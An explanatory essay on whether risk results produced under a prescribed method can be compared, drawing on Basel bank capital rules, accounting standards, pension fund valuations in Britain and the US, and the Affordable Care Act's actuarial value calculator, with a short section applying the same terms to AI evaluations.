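# Can risk assessments made under one prescribed method be compared?

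## What does it mean for risk results to be comparable?

Regulators of pension funds, health insurers and banks often require every firm they supervise to measure its risk in the same way. The regulator, or a body that sets standards for several regulators, specifies the calculation or test procedure and its assumptions. A procedure required in this way is a prescribed method. An entity is whatever the method assesses, such as a fund, an insurance plan, a bank or a developer of artificial intelligence (AI). Regulators prescribe methods partly to secure a minimum standard and partly because investors, scheme members and supervisors want to compare entities' figures and learn from the differences.

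Suppose two firms assess their risk using the method their regulator requires, and both follow the instructions. Firm A reports a risk of 8 and firm B a risk of 6. A may be riskier, but the gap could also arise because one of the method's assumptions fits one firm poorly, or because the firms interpreted an instruction differently. The regulator cannot tell from the figures alone which of these explains the gap.

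How much room there is for this depends on what the method fixes. It always fixes a formula or procedure and usually some assumptions, such as an interest rate or a table of death rates. Sometimes the regulator also supplies the data. Everything else is left to the entity, and in banking that can be a great deal. A bank multiplies each of its assets by a risk weight, adds up the results to get its risk-weighted assets, and must hold capital worth at least a set percentage of that total. Under the first international agreement, the Basel Accord of 1988, the weights came from a simple list for broad classes of asset. From 1996 on, later versions let banks calculate much of this with their own models if their supervisor agreed. *The regulatory framework* (2013), a discussion paper from the Basel Committee, the international group of bank supervisors behind these rules, describes what the rules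 leave open. Banks choose between standard and advanced approaches, and within the advanced ones they choose how to model. They differ in how they interpret the same information and in how cautiously they grade a borrower or estimate the chance of default. National supervisors also have options of their own, and accounting rules vary from country to country.

In the same paper, the Basel Committee defines perfect comparability, which the rules ought to achieve, as having three parts. First, two banks with identical risk profiles arrive at the same risk-weighted assets, and two banks with different profiles arrive at figures that differ in proportion to the difference in risk. Second, a bank's figure stays the same over time if its risks do, and changes in proportion when they change. Third, people can understand and explain any differences between banks, between countries and over time.

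Risk results are comparable only if equal risks give equal results and different risks give different results. A method that gave every bank the same number would meet the first requirement but not the second. The 1988 Accord was weak on the second. If one weight covers every loan to a company, a bank that lends to sound companies and a bank that lends to shaky ones report the same figure for the same volume of loans. The Basel Committee conceded that capital ratios under the old Accord could be compared, but that the comparison might not mean much.

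Accountants have argued about comparability for longer. The Conceptual Framework of the IFRS Foundation, whose board writes accounting standards for international use, states that "Comparability is not uniformity" and explains that "like things must look alike and different things must look different." The American text, the FASB's *Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting* (2018), has identical wording. Both boards use "consistency" to mean using the same methods on the same items, and they treat it as a means to comparability.

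*Comparability of disclosures* (2015), a paper giving the views of International Accounting Standards Board staff rather than the board itself, describes two airlines that each list "aircraft" among their assets. One flies freight and the other passengers, or one flies long routes and the other short ones, so their aircraft wear out at different rates and earn money in different ways. The label is correct in both accounts, but it misleads a reader who takes it to mean that the two fleets are economically alike. The staff use "uniformity" to mean standardisation regardless of whether the items are the same.

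The IFRS Foundation also warns that comparability suffers when firms may account for the same thing in different ways, so the principle does not let each firm pick its own method. It can support either different methods or a single one, depending on which differences between firms deserve recognition. Firms are not neutral judges of that, since any firm that would look better under another rule has a reason to present itself as a special case. The Basel Committee counted banks' requests for special treatment of certain lines of business among the causes of complexity and lost comparability.

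### Repeatability, accuracy and compliance

Comparability is easy to confuse with other desirable properties of a measurement, such as repeatability. In ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results*, the standard on the subject, repeatability concerns how far results scatter when every factor that influences them stays constant. A pension fund that runs the required formula twice on the same membership records gets exactly the same answer, even if the required death rates are badly wrong for its members.

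The JCGM's international vocabulary of metrology defines *measurement accuracy* as the closeness of a measured value to the true value. A single result can be accurate, whereas a comparison takes at least two. A bathroom scale that reads three kilos heavy is inaccurate for everyone in the household but still shows correctly who weighs most. Risk is harder to assess because nobody can look up its true value. The Basel Committee calls risk unobservable and holds that only later events can show whether a method distinguished sound banks from those likely to fail. Even then, a bank's survival through the year does not show that its risk was low. Accountants deal with this problem by judging the process. The IFRS Foundation says an estimate of something unobservable can be faithful if the firm labels it as an estimate, explains its limits, and makes no error in choosing and applying the procedure.

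Two risk results can comply with the same rules without being comparable. Under the Basel rules as they stood in 2013, a national supervisor could have its banks weight a claim on another bank either by the credit rating of that bank's country or by the bank's own rating. Lenders in two countries could therefore report different weights for the same claim on the same bank, and both would be following the rules. An auditor could check each figure by what the FASB calls indirect verification, which means recalculating it from the inputs and method the lender used, and would find no error in either.

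Metrologists also use "comparable" in a much weaker sense than the Basel definition. Under the JCGM's definition of *metrological comparability of measurement results*, two results are comparable if both trace back to the same reference. The distance from the Earth to the Moon is comparable with the distance from Paris to London because both are in metres. Any two risk figures in the same unit would seem to pass this test. The test is enough for lengths because a metre is the same length everywhere, but there is no standard unit of bank risk against which to check the models.

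### Where a gap between two results comes from

A simple formula keeps the possible sources of error apart:

reported result = true risk + misfit + application difference

True risk here is the figure a perfect method would give, on the same scale as the reported one. Misfit is the error that arises when a prescribed assumption does not describe the particular entity. Application difference arises because entities carry out the same method differently. For a single entity, it is the effect on the result of departing from one agreed way of applying the method. It also includes chance variation between runs, which makes two runs of the same method disagree. Nobody can observe the terms on the right separately, but the formula is useful for working out how a given kind of error affects a comparison.

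Write T for true risk, M for misfit and D for application difference, and subtract firm B's result from firm A's:

reported gap = (T of A − T of B) + (M of A − M of B) + (D of A − D of B)

An error that is the same for both firms cancels out when one figure is subtracted from the other. If the required interest rate is wrong in a way that adds 3 to every firm's figure, the gap between A and B does not change. An error in only one firm's figure changes the gap by its full size, and errors in opposite directions change it by their combined size. The following invented figures show three cases, with a regulatory limit of 10.

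| | Firm A | Firm B | Which looks riskier | Size of gap | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True risk | 6 | 8 | B | 2 | neither |
| Both results 3 too high | 9 | 11 | B | 2 | B |
| A 2 too high, B 2 too low | 8 | 6 | A | 2 | neither |
| Both results doubled | 12 | 16 | B | 4 | both |

Suppose a regulator has risk results of 8 for firm A and 6 for firm B. If both results are 3 too high, the method is biased but still ranks the firms correctly. If A's result is 2 too high and B's is 2 too low, the errors average to zero, but the true values are 6 for A and 8 for B, so the method ranks A as riskier when it is the safer firm.

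"Right on average" can refer to two different averages. The JCGM's *measurement trueness* concerns the average of endlessly repeated measurements of one thing. Repetition averages out chance errors but not misfit, which is the same each time. The other average is taken across entities. A regulator who finds that a method's errors sum to zero across a whole industry has learned little about any particular pair of entities in it.

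A bound on the errors specific to each firm could settle the order of two results. Suppose someone could show that, after removing the error common to all firms, no firm's remaining error exceeds e in either direction. Two such errors can change the gap between results by at most 2e. Any two results more than 2e apart are then in the right order, but the order of closer results remains uncertain. If e is 2, for example, a firm with a reported 8 could be more or less risky than a firm with a reported 6.

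ISO similarly splits a laboratory's measurement into a general mean, a bias specific to the laboratory, and an error term, and treats the bias of the method itself separately. The accuracy experiments behind this model assume that every laboratory measures an identical item. Any misfit between the method and the item is therefore the same for every laboratory and drops out of the comparison, which makes the experiments good at exposing differences in how laboratories apply the method. Bank supervisors use the same design when they ask many banks to calculate the risk of one invented portfolio. Because every bank assesses the same portfolio, the design cannot reveal an assumption that fits one bank's real business but not another's.

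The history of the Basel rules looks like a trade-off between the two kinds of error. A short list of common weights left banks little room to differ but fitted many of them poorly. Internal models were meant to fit better, but they gave each bank far more to decide. The Basel Committee observed in 2013 that finer measurement of risk should in principle make results more comparable, but that too much national discretion or variation in the models' inputs can undo this.

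### What the result is for

How much error matters depends on how the figure is used. The simplest use, checking a result against a limit, is in one respect the least forgiving, because one firm's result is not subtracted from another's and so shared error does not cancel. In the table, an error of 3 leaves the ranking intact but puts B over a limit that it does not truly exceed. A large error can be harmless if the firm is far from the limit, and a regulator that knows the size of a common bias can move the limit to match. For results near the limit, ISO cautions that a difference between a test result and a specified value may lie within unavoidable random error, in which case it does not establish a real deviation.

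A ranking only has to put risks in the right order, so it doesn't change if all the results share the same bias or are all doubled. Firm-specific errors can change the order, first where true risks are close together. A long league table may therefore separate its top from its bottom quite reliably even if the order of neighbouring entries is meaningless.

Measuring how much riskier one firm is than another requires more than a correct ranking. Doubling every result doubles the gap between A and B, but B is still a third riskier than A. Adding 3 to both results, from 6 and 8 to 9 and 11, preserves the gap but makes B only 22 per cent riskier. Stating the difference in points therefore requires a correct scale, while stating it as a percentage requires a correct zero but not a correct scale. Firm-specific errors distort both measures, even when they are too small to change the ranking. The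 proportionality in the Basel definition is necessary for measuring a gap, though not for ranking firms.

Comparing one firm with itself over time cancels the error from the method's poor fit to that firm, as long as the error stays constant. The firm's trend can therefore be informative even if the method suits it so badly that its place in the ranking is worthless. The trend becomes unreliable if the firm changes its business so that the assumptions fit it better or worse than before, or if the regulator revises the method. A revision that affects all firms equally doesn't change this year's ranking, but it makes this year's figures incomparable with last year's unless firms restate the old ones. The IASB staff paper makes the general point that a single set of accounts cannot always satisfy both those who want to compare firms and those who want to compare years.

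### The terms for AI

AI developers mostly assess their own products by methods they choose. NIST, the American standards institute, described consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge" in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance that was open until 31 March 2026.

A model is a trained program that turns an input, such as a written question, into an output. A developer is the organisation that builds the model. An evaluation is a test of what the model can do or how it behaves, typically a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions during a test. A safeguard is a measure that reduces harm from the model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its output or limiting who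 has access. A risk estimate is a statement of how likely and how severe some harm is, so an evaluation score alone is not a risk estimate.

The error formula also applies here. When two developers give their models the same tasks through different harnesses, they create an application difference. A test that suits one kind of model better than another produces misfit, a problem that specialists in psychological testing study as measurement invariance. Common guidance so far is incomplete. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on automated evaluations, excludes safeguard testing, the interpretation of results, and tests of models that act as agents, using tools over long tasks. It leaves out agent tests because the design of the surrounding software and the closed test environment raises separate questions.

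## Why can pension funds valued on the same assumptions still be ranked wrongly?

A defined benefit pension fund promises its members a retirement income based on their pay and years of service, and it holds investments to pay for that income. Nobody will know the full cost until the last member has died, so an actuary estimates it every year or every few years and compares the estimate with the value of the investments. Employers and regulators treat the result as a measure of risk, because employers or taxpayers will have to pay more later if the fund holds too little.

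### How an actuary values a fund

The actuary first uses the membership records, which list each member's age, pay and pension earned so far, to project what the fund will pay in each future year under its rules. If pensions depend on final salary, the projection needs an assumption about pay growth, because a 40-year-old member's pension depends on what she will earn just before she retires. If pensions rise with prices, it also needs an assumption about inflation.

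Some of these payments will never fall due because the member will die first. The actuary multiplies each projected payment by the probability that the member is alive to receive it, using a table of death rates and an allowance for people living longer in future. Other assumptions cover members who leave their jobs, retire early or become too ill to work.

The last step is discounting. A payment due in twenty years costs less than its face value today, because money set aside now earns a return in the meantime. Suppose a fund owes a member £10,000 in twenty years' time if she is alive, and the chance of that is 80 per cent. The expected payment is £8,000. At a discount rate of 4 per cent a year its value today is £3,651, and at 5 per cent it is £3,015. One extra percentage point has removed 17 per cent of the cost without changing anything about the member or her pension. Adding up all members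 and all years gives the liability, where i is the discount rate:

liability = sum over all future years t of (expected payment in year t) ÷ (1 + i)^t

funding level = assets ÷ liability

A fund whose funding level (called the funded ratio in the US) is 100 per cent holds exactly what the actuary thinks it needs today.

### How much depends on the actuary

Two competent actuaries can choose different assumptions for the same fund, either because they disagree about the future or because one is more cautious. An actuary who wants the fund to have enough money even if investments disappoint will pick a lower discount rate, and so report a higher liability, than one who aims for an even chance of having enough.

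In *Who Measures Long-Term Liabilities?*, a paper marked "Preliminary and incomplete", Lauletta (2026) tried to measure how much the choice of actuarial firm affects the reported finances of American public pension plans. Each plan's board approves the assumptions, but many board members lack the training to judge them and rely on the actuary, whom the board hires and can replace. Lauletta, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, assembled records for more than 200 state and local plans from 2001 to 2022, covering about 95 per cent of the sector's assets.

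A straight comparison of one firm's clients with another's would prove little, since the firms may attract different sorts of plan. Lauletta relied instead on plans that changed firm. The model splits each reported figure into several parts:

reported figure = plan effect + year effect + firm effect + effect of measured plan characteristics + error

The plan effect accounts for permanent differences between plans, and the year effect accounts for market movements that affect all plans in a given year. The measured characteristics are membership, average wages and benefits, and the market value of the assets. If a plan's reported figures shift when it changes actuary, and none of these factors explains the shift, the model attributes it to the actuarial firms.

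A plan valued by an actuarial firm at the 75th percentile has a funded ratio about 5 percentage points higher than an otherwise comparable plan valued by a firm at the 25th. Across the same range, reported liabilities vary by about 6 per cent and discount rates by about a quarter of a percentage point. Firms with higher funded ratios tend to report lower liabilities, so most of the difference seems to come from how they value the promised benefits. Actuaries have less freedom in valuing the assets, although many plans spread investment gains and losses over several years.

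Small firms, which Lauletta defines as those that have served plans in fewer than five states, report more favourable figures. In years when a plan used one, its funded ratio was about 2.5 points higher and its liabilities 3 per cent lower. Switching firms had little effect on average, but when plans moved from one small firm to another, funded ratios rose and required contributions fell. This is consistent with some plans shopping for a more favourable valuation, though Lauletta cautions that it does not prove manipulation. A change in when assumptions are updated could produce the same pattern.

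Lauletta also looked at malpractice lawsuits against seven firms. After a firm was sued, its other clients reported funded ratios about 2 points higher, with lower liabilities and slightly higher discount rates. The sued firms seem to have become less cautious, and Lauletta suggests they were trying to keep their clients.

Lauletta calculated that if every plan had used a firm at the 75th percentile for liabilities, reported liabilities in 2022 would have been about $134 billion (2.1 per cent) higher. With a firm at the 90th percentile, they would have been $552 billion (8.8 per cent) higher. These totals come without confidence intervals and are based on a small network of roughly 220 plans and 35 firms, in which noise makes firms look more important than they are. When Lauletta corrected for this, the share of variation due to firms fell markedly. The correction also requires dropping many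 thinly connected firms, including some of the small ones, so Lauletta treats the corrected figure as probably a lower bound. Plans may also change actuary just when their own circumstances are changing, in which case the firm is not the only cause of the change in reported liabilities.

Even a modest firm effect makes plans harder to compare, because it has nothing to do with their members or money. The natural response is a standard basis, a common set of actuarial assumptions that every fund applies for comparison.

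### The same assumptions, the wrong order

Two hypothetical funds each pay their pensioners a total of 10 million a year, at the end of the year, and have no other members. The regulator requires both to use a discount rate of 4 per cent and assume that payments last 20 years. At a discount rate of i, the value today of 1 a year for n years is (1 − (1 + i)^−n) ÷ i. For 20 years at 4 per cent this is 13.59, so both funds report a liability of 135.9 million. Fund A holds assets of 130 million and fund B 135 million, so B looks better funded.

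Now suppose A's pensioners worked in heavy industry and die younger than the regulator assumed, while B's worked in offices and live longer. Payments actually last 18 years at A and 23 years at B.

| | Fund A | Fund B |
|---|---|---|
| Assets (million) | 130 | 135 |
| Liability on the prescribed 20 years (million) | 135.9 | 135.9 |
| Funding level on the prescribed basis | 95.7% | 99.3% |
| Years that payments actually last | 18 | 23 |
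| Liability over those years (million) | 126.6 | 148.6 |
| Funding level over those years | 102.7% | 90.9% |

Fund A has more than it needs, and Fund B is 13.6 million short. Both actuaries followed the instructions and calculated correctly. The error comes entirely from the 20-year assumption, which is too long for A and too short for B, so it pushes their results in opposite directions. If payments had lasted 23 years at both funds, B would still have been ahead, at 90.9 per cent against A's 87.5.

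A smaller misfit than the one in the table can also make the ranking wrong. B holds 3.8 per cent more than A, so the order is wrong whenever B's true liability exceeds A's by more than 3.8 per cent. This happens, for example, if pensions are paid for 19 years at A and 21 at B, which gives funding levels of 99.0 and 96.2 per cent.

A regulator could prescribe the discount rate and let each fund estimate survival from its own records. This would remove much of the mismatch in the example for a large fund with decades of data. But a small fund has few deaths on which to base an estimate, and every fund would have to judge how fast lifespans will increase, so funds would regain some of the discretion that the standard assumptions were meant to remove.

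The prescribed discount rate can also be wrong for a fund, depending on what the reader wants to know. If A holds mostly bonds and B mostly shares, B can expect a higher return. Using one rate for both funds makes sense for comparing how much each has set aside against its promises, but a reader who wants to know whether each fund's own portfolio is likely to cover its pensions will want a separate rate for each, based on its expected return.

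### Why own assumptions do not solve the problem

Letting each fund choose its own assumptions when the prescribed ones fit badly can also distort the ranking. Suppose A and B both get survival exactly right, at 18 and 23 years. They invest in the same way, but A's trustees are cautious and keep the 4 per cent rate, while B's choose 5.5 per cent. A reports 102.7 per cent as before. B's liability falls to 128.8 million and its funding level rises to 104.9 per cent, which puts it ahead again, this time because its trustees were less cautious.

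Something close to this happens in Britain's Local Government Pension Scheme (LGPS), which provides pensions for council workers and employees of some related bodies. Members build up benefits under national rules, but separate local funds hold the money, 87 in England and Wales and 12 in Scotland. Each fund appoints its own actuary, who values it every three years on a local basis, meaning assumptions chosen for that fund, and uses the valuation to set what employers pay. A local basis must be prudent, meaning the actuary should think events are more likely than not to turn out better than assumed.

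Under section 13 of the Public Service Pensions Act 2013, ministers appoint the Government Actuary to review these valuations. The Government Actuary must report whether the valuations comply with the scheme's regulations, whether employers' contributions are enough to keep the funds solvent and cost-efficient in the long run, and whether each valuation is "not inconsistent" with the others. The latest Scottish review, *Local Government Pension Scheme (Scotland)* (Dunsire and Foster, 2025), splits the last test in two. Presentational consistency means a reader can find the same information in every report. Evidential consistency also requires that the methods and assumptions behind the information allow a like-for-like comparison.

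Presentation has become more consistent in Scotland, where every fund now publishes a dashboard of key figures in a standard format. Evidential consistency has been harder to achieve. Professional Pensions' *GAD completes review of LGPS valuation in Scotland* reports that the Government Actuary's review of the 2017 valuations recommended a standardised calculation for comparing funds. Scottish funds now report on both their local basis and the standard basis drawn up by the scheme's advisory board for England and Wales. Dunsire, who is the Government Actuary, and Foster compare three funds, each with a different actuarial firm.

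| Fund | Local basis, 2020 | Local basis, 2023 | Standard basis, 2020 | Standard basis, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tayside | 109% | 110% | 127% | 131% |
| North East Scotland | 103% | 126% | 125% | 129% |
| Fife | 97% | 151% | 115% | 126% |

In 2020 Tayside ranked first and Fife last on both the local and the standard basis. By 2023 the order had reversed on the local basis but was unchanged on the standard basis. Over those three years, Fife's local funding level rose by 54 points and Tayside's by 1, although market conditions were the same for both funds and their levels on the standard basis rose by 11 points for Fife and 4 for Tayside.

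The cause is that the three firms derive discount rates differently. Hymans Robertson, which advises Fife, simulates many possible futures for a fund's investments. Barnett Waddingham, which advises Tayside, takes a weighted average of prudent long-term returns on each class of asset and smooths its market data over six months. Mercer, which advises North East Scotland, starts from inflation and adds an allowance for real returns, less a margin for prudence. The three approaches gave similar rates in 2020. When yields on long-dated gilts (British government bonds) rose sharply in the second half of 2022, the rates spread out, with Hymans Robertson's clients at the top and Tayside at the bottom. All nine open funds that Hymans Robertson advises now report a higher funding level on their local basis than on the standard one, while the other two open funds report a lower level.

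On the standard basis, the three funding levels lie within 5 points of each other. The invented example shows that a two-year difference in how long pensions last can shift a comparison by more than that, so the standard basis doesn't establish that Tayside is the best funded. It is safer to conclude that the three funds are in similar shape, as Dunsire and Foster do, although the similarity can't be seen in the local figures.

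They are also a poor guide to what employers pay. Contributions fell at all three funds between the two valuations, but Fife's employers still paid the most in 2023, at 21.3 per cent of pay. The rate was 15.8 per cent at Tayside and 14.0 per cent in North East Scotland. Contributions depend on each fund's funding level and on its policy for using a surplus and keeping rates steady.

A fund's discount rate alone does not show how cautious the fund is. Hymans Robertson's Scottish clients each choose a level of prudence, which ranged from 70 to 80 per cent in 2023. Riskier investments have a higher expected return, which can justify a higher discount rate, but funds that hold them have generally chosen more prudence, which lowers the rate. Two funds can therefore have similar rates even though one holds riskier investments and has chosen more prudence than the other.

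### England and Wales in 2025

The LGPS Scheme Advisory Board (2026) reports that the latest valuations of the funds in England and Wales, as at 31 March 2025, put the overall funding level on local bases at 122 per cent, up from 107 per cent in 2022. The combined surplus rose from £22.1 billion to £72.9 billion. All but six funds improved.

Most funds' funding levels fell on the standard basis. The LGPS Scheme Advisory Board reports in its detailed results that the average was 111 per cent in 2025, down from 117 per cent in 2022. The board used a standard discount rate of 4.45 per cent in both years, while the average local rate rose from 4.4 to 5.5 per cent. In 2022 most funds had a higher funding level on the standard basis than on their own, but by 2025 most had a lower one.

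Local rates have also moved further apart. The real discount rate, the rate above assumed inflation, ranged from 0.7 to 2.3 per cent in 2022 and from 2.0 to 4.5 per cent in 2025. The board estimates that a fall of 0.2 points in the real rate could raise liabilities by around 4 per cent. If that held across the whole 2025 range, the fund with the lowest rate would value the same pensions about 60 per cent higher than the fund with the highest. The Isle of Wight fund had both the largest increase in its real rate, 2.8 points, and the largest rise in its local funding level, 47 points. The London Pensions Fund Authority raised its real rate the least, by 0.1 points, and had the largest fall in funding level, 8 points. Ranking funds by improvement in their local funding levels would largely rank them by how much their assumptions changed.

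The fund in last place also changes with the basis, from Berkshire at 86 per cent on local bases to Waltham Forest at 79 per cent on the standard basis. Kensington and Chelsea comes first on both, at 175 and 159 per cent, because its lead is too large for the change in assumptions to reverse. Survival assumptions vary much less than discount rates. Assumed life expectancy for a man aged 65 ranged from 20.6 to 22.6 years in 2025, and some of that range reflects real differences between memberships. A two-year difference can change the order of funds that are close together in the table, but it cannot explain a gap of 80 or 90 points between first and last.

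The Government Actuary's review of these valuations was still to come when the board published its results in July 2026. An adviser at the consultancy Isio says in Actuarial Post's *LGPS Index suggests government accelerate actuarial review* that such a review can take around 18 months. The latest completed review for England and Wales, announced in the Government Actuary's Department's *Review of LGPS fund valuations*, covers the 2022 valuations. The next will look at, among other things, which funds are releasing their surpluses fastest and slowest (Government Actuary's Department, 2025).

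### Reporting on two bases

Dunsire and Foster warn against replacing local figures with the standard basis, even though local figures are hard to compare. The standard basis makes comparison easier, but it is unsuitable for deciding how much money a fund needs, because a funding basis should reflect the fund's own characteristics. It also does not reflect market conditions. It did not change when bond yields and expected returns rose after 2020, so it is a poor guide to whether a fund can pay its pensions.

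The frozen rate also complicates comparisons over time. Holding it at 4.45 per cent lets a reader see how investment returns and pension increases affected a fund between 2022 and 2025, separately from any change in assumptions. But that rate was close to the average local rate in 2022 and a full percentage point below it in 2025. The fall from 117 to 111 per cent is therefore weak evidence that the funds became less able to pay.

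The Government Actuary's Department assesses solvency on a different common basis, its best estimate. This reflects market conditions at the valuation date and contains no prudence, so outcomes are as likely to be better than assumed as worse. The Scottish funds were 152 per cent funded on this basis in 2023, compared with 141 per cent on their local bases. The best estimate can also fit individual funds poorly, because it assumes the average investment strategy of the whole scheme, which may not resemble a particular fund's. Dunsire and Foster add that other reasonable best estimates could give materially different results.

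The two published funding levels are most useful together. If every local basis differed from the standard one in the same way, the funds would fall on a straight line when one level is plotted against the other. The scatter around such a line shows how much of the variation in local figures comes from local assumptions. In Scotland in 2023, the gap ranged from Fife, whose funding level was 25 points lower on the standard basis than on its local one, to Tayside, whose level was 21 points higher. A gap like Fife's gives readers a reason to ask the fund why its assumptions differ from the standard ones. The two figures alone can't explain the gap, because it can reflect a different investment strategy just as easily as a different appetite for risk.

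The LGPS Scheme Advisory Board defends the variety of local approaches as a strength of the scheme. It argues that funds can tailor contributions to what their employers can afford, that different methods can be tested against one another, and that the taxpayer does not depend on a single set of assumptions that might be wrong. These are good reasons to let funds choose a basis for setting contributions, but they do not make the resulting funding levels easier to compare. There is still a case for publishing a standard figure alongside those levels.

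Agreeing on principles is not enough to produce that figure. Ten of the twelve Scottish funds followed a common set of principles for analysing climate risk, but Hymans Robertson's clients mostly reported how a hotter world would change their chance of being fully funded, while the other two firms' clients reported its effect on the funding level. In the high-temperature scenario, funding at North East Scotland was 69 per cent of its baseline and at Tayside 93 per cent. The principles let each fund choose its own assumptions within a scenario, so nobody can tell how much of that difference is due to climate risk. Dunsire and Foster advise against comparing funds even among Hymans Robertson's clients.

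### The American low-default-risk measure

The US Actuarial Standards Board revised its standard on pension valuations, Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 4, in December 2021. Since February 2023, the revised standard has required actuaries who value a plan for funding purposes to disclose a second figure, the low-default-risk obligation measure. This is the value of the benefits earned so far, discounted at the yields on bonds that are very unlikely to default and that pay out at roughly the same times as the pensions.

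The Board required the measure because it thought users of a valuation needed more information about a plan's funded status. They need it because American public plans, as Lauletta explains, generally discount their liabilities at the long-run return they expect on their own investments. A plan that moves money from bonds into shares can therefore raise its expected return and lower its reported liability, although it owes its members the same as before.

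A hypothetical pension plan owes 10 million a year for 20 years and expects to earn 7 per cent. Discounted at that rate, its liability is 105.9 million, and if it holds that much in assets, it reports a funded ratio of 100 per cent. Discounted at a bond yield of 4.5 per cent, the same payments are worth 130.1 million, and the ratio is 81 per cent.

Associations of public pension plans objected that people would misread the larger number. A critic of the plan could present 130 million as its real debt and the 24 million difference as a bill that taxpayers must pay at once. But the plan holds a mixed portfolio that it expects to earn more than bonds, and it sets contributions on that expectation. The measure also moves with bond yields, so it can jump in a year when nothing about the plan's members or investment policy has changed.

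Defenders reply that the Board did not intend the measure to set contributions, and that actuaries must publish commentary explaining what it means for the plan's funding and the security of benefits. They read the 24 million as what the plan expects to save by taking investment risk, which somebody will have to pay if the extra returns do not arrive. Many financial economists go further and argue that a promise should be discounted according to how certain it is to be paid, whatever the plan invests in. The objection about misreading is fair, but it applies equally to the original figure, because a reader who sees only "100 per cent funded" may not realise that the result depends on earning 7 per cent a year.

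The measure is less useful for comparing plans than the British standard basis because it leaves more to the actuary's choice. It removes the expected return on the plan's own investments from the calculation, but the actuary can choose among several kinds of yield, including those on Treasury bonds and on highly rated corporate or municipal bonds, and can keep the plan's own assumptions about survival and retirement. Lauletta cites research in which a change of one percentage point in the discount rate changes liabilities by about 10 per cent. On that estimate, two actuaries who chose yields half a point apart would report liabilities about 5 per cent apart for identical promises.

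## What changes when the regulator also supplies the calculator and the data?

A standard basis for pensions fixes the assumptions, but each fund's actuary still does the calculation, using the fund's own membership records. The US government leaves health insurers much less to decide. Under the Affordable Care Act, a 2010 law, the government supplies the formula, the software and a standard population for plans that individuals and small employers buy, and the insurer enters the terms of its plan.

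The software returns the plan's actuarial value, which is the share of the standard population's costs for covered care that the plan would pay, with members paying the rest. The Act sets four levels: bronze plans have an actuarial value of 60 per cent, silver 70, gold 80 and platinum 90. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that maintains the calculator, sets out the permitted margins in its *Final 2027 Actuarial Value (AV) Calculator Methodology* (2026). Most plans can be up to 2 percentage points above or below their level, but silver plans for individuals cannot go below 70 per cent and some bronze plans can go as high as 65.

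### Three firms and one plan

Before the calculator existed, the health research organisation KFF wanted to know what deductibles the new plans might have. A deductible is the amount a member pays for care each year before the plan starts to contribute. Such projections vary with the method and the database, so KFF's *What the Actuarial Values in the Affordable Care Act Mean* (2011) used projections from three actuarial firms.

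*Actuarial Value under the Affordable Care Act* (McDevitt and Lore, 2012), a study for the consumer group Consumers Union, describes how three firms calculated the deductible that would give a plan an actuarial value of 70 per cent. The firms agreed in advance on some key assumptions, including average spending per person, but each used its own model and population data. Members of the plan pay 20 per cent of costs above the deductible until they have spent $6,350 in a year. One firm arrived at a deductible of $4,200, and the others at $2,050 and $1,850. For bronze plans, the firms' deductibles ranged from $2,750 to $6,350, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Researchers some post PPACA deductibles could be high* (2011).

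The firm with the $4,200 deductible used a federal household survey, while the other two used insurers' claims records. McDevitt and Lore blame the survey. The most expensive 1 per cent of people account for about a quarter of all spending, but the survey had only about 19,000 privately insured respondents, and heavy users of care struggle to recall all of it.

That cannot be the whole explanation. The firms had agreed on average spending, so if a model understates the sickest members' bills, a larger share of the total falls in the range that members pay themselves. That alone would lower the deductible needed to reach 70 per cent, not raise it. Something else in that firm's model or data must have mattered more, and an outsider cannot tell what. McDevitt and Lore's remedy was to give every actuary the same data and the same model.

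### From plan terms to a percentage

CMS starts with insurers' claims records for 2021 to 2023, which after exclusions cover about 36.5 million people in 67,000 plans. It projects the costs to 2027 and reweights the records to match the mix of ages, sexes and plan types it expects in that year's market. It also caps each person's annual spending at the 99.5th percentile so that a few very large bills do not dominate the result.

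CMS then ranks people by what their care cost and builds a claims table, which actuaries call a continuance table. For each amount of annual spending, the table gives the average cost per person, counting each person's spending only up to that amount. Each metal level has its own set of tables.

The insurer enters the metal level it is aiming for, which determines the tables. It also enters the deductible, the split of costs above the deductible (coinsurance), any fixed fees for particular services (copays), and the annual limit on what a member pays. The calculator looks up the average cost per person and works out how much of it the plan pays in three ranges of spending:

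- Below the deductible, the plan pays only for services that it covers from the first dollar, such as preventive care.
- Between the deductible and the point at which the member reaches the annual limit, the plan and the member share the cost.
- Above that point, the plan pays everything.

The software divides the plan's total by the average cost to get the actuarial value, then checks whether it falls within the range for the chosen level. Further steps cover employers' contributions to health accounts and plans with two tiers of doctors and hospitals.

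For a plan with no copays or free services, the calculation reduces to one line:

actuarial value = 1 − F(d) − c × (F(m) − F(d))

Here F(x) is the share of all spending that falls within each person's first x dollars, d is the deductible, c is the member's share of costs above it, and m is the cost of care at which the member reaches the annual limit.

### Two plans worth 70 per cent

McDevitt and Lore publish a claims table for American adults at 2010 prices, in which spending averages $5,542 a year. Of that spending, 12.2 per cent falls within each person's first $1,000 and 71.2 per cent within the first $25,000. Linear interpolation between neighbouring rows, the method the federal calculator uses, gives 29.9 per cent for the first $3,500.

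Two invented plans both have an actuarial value of 70.1 per cent and qualify as silver. The low-deductible plan has a deductible of $1,000, charges members 30 per cent of costs above it, and limits their payments to $8,200, which they reach when their care costs $25,000. Costs up to the deductible make up 12.2 per cent of all spending, and costs between $1,000 and $25,000 make up another 59.0 per cent. Members pay all of the first share and 30 per cent of the second, or 29.9 per cent of all spending. The high-deductible plan charges members the first $3,500 and nothing more, which also comes to 29.9 per cent.

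| Cost of a member's care in a year | Member pays, low-deductible plan | Member pays, high-deductible plan |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | $500 | $500 |
| $1,571 (median adult) | $1,171 | $1,571 |
| $3,000 | $1,600 | $3,000 |
| $18,997 (95th percentile) | $6,399 | $3,500 |
| $50,000 | $8,200 | $3,500 |

A fairly healthy member with $3,000 of bills pays almost twice as much in the high-deductible plan as in the low-deductible one, but a seriously ill member with $50,000 of bills pays more than twice as much in the low-deductible plan. Both actuarial values are correct, because the average adult would pay $1,657 a year in either plan.

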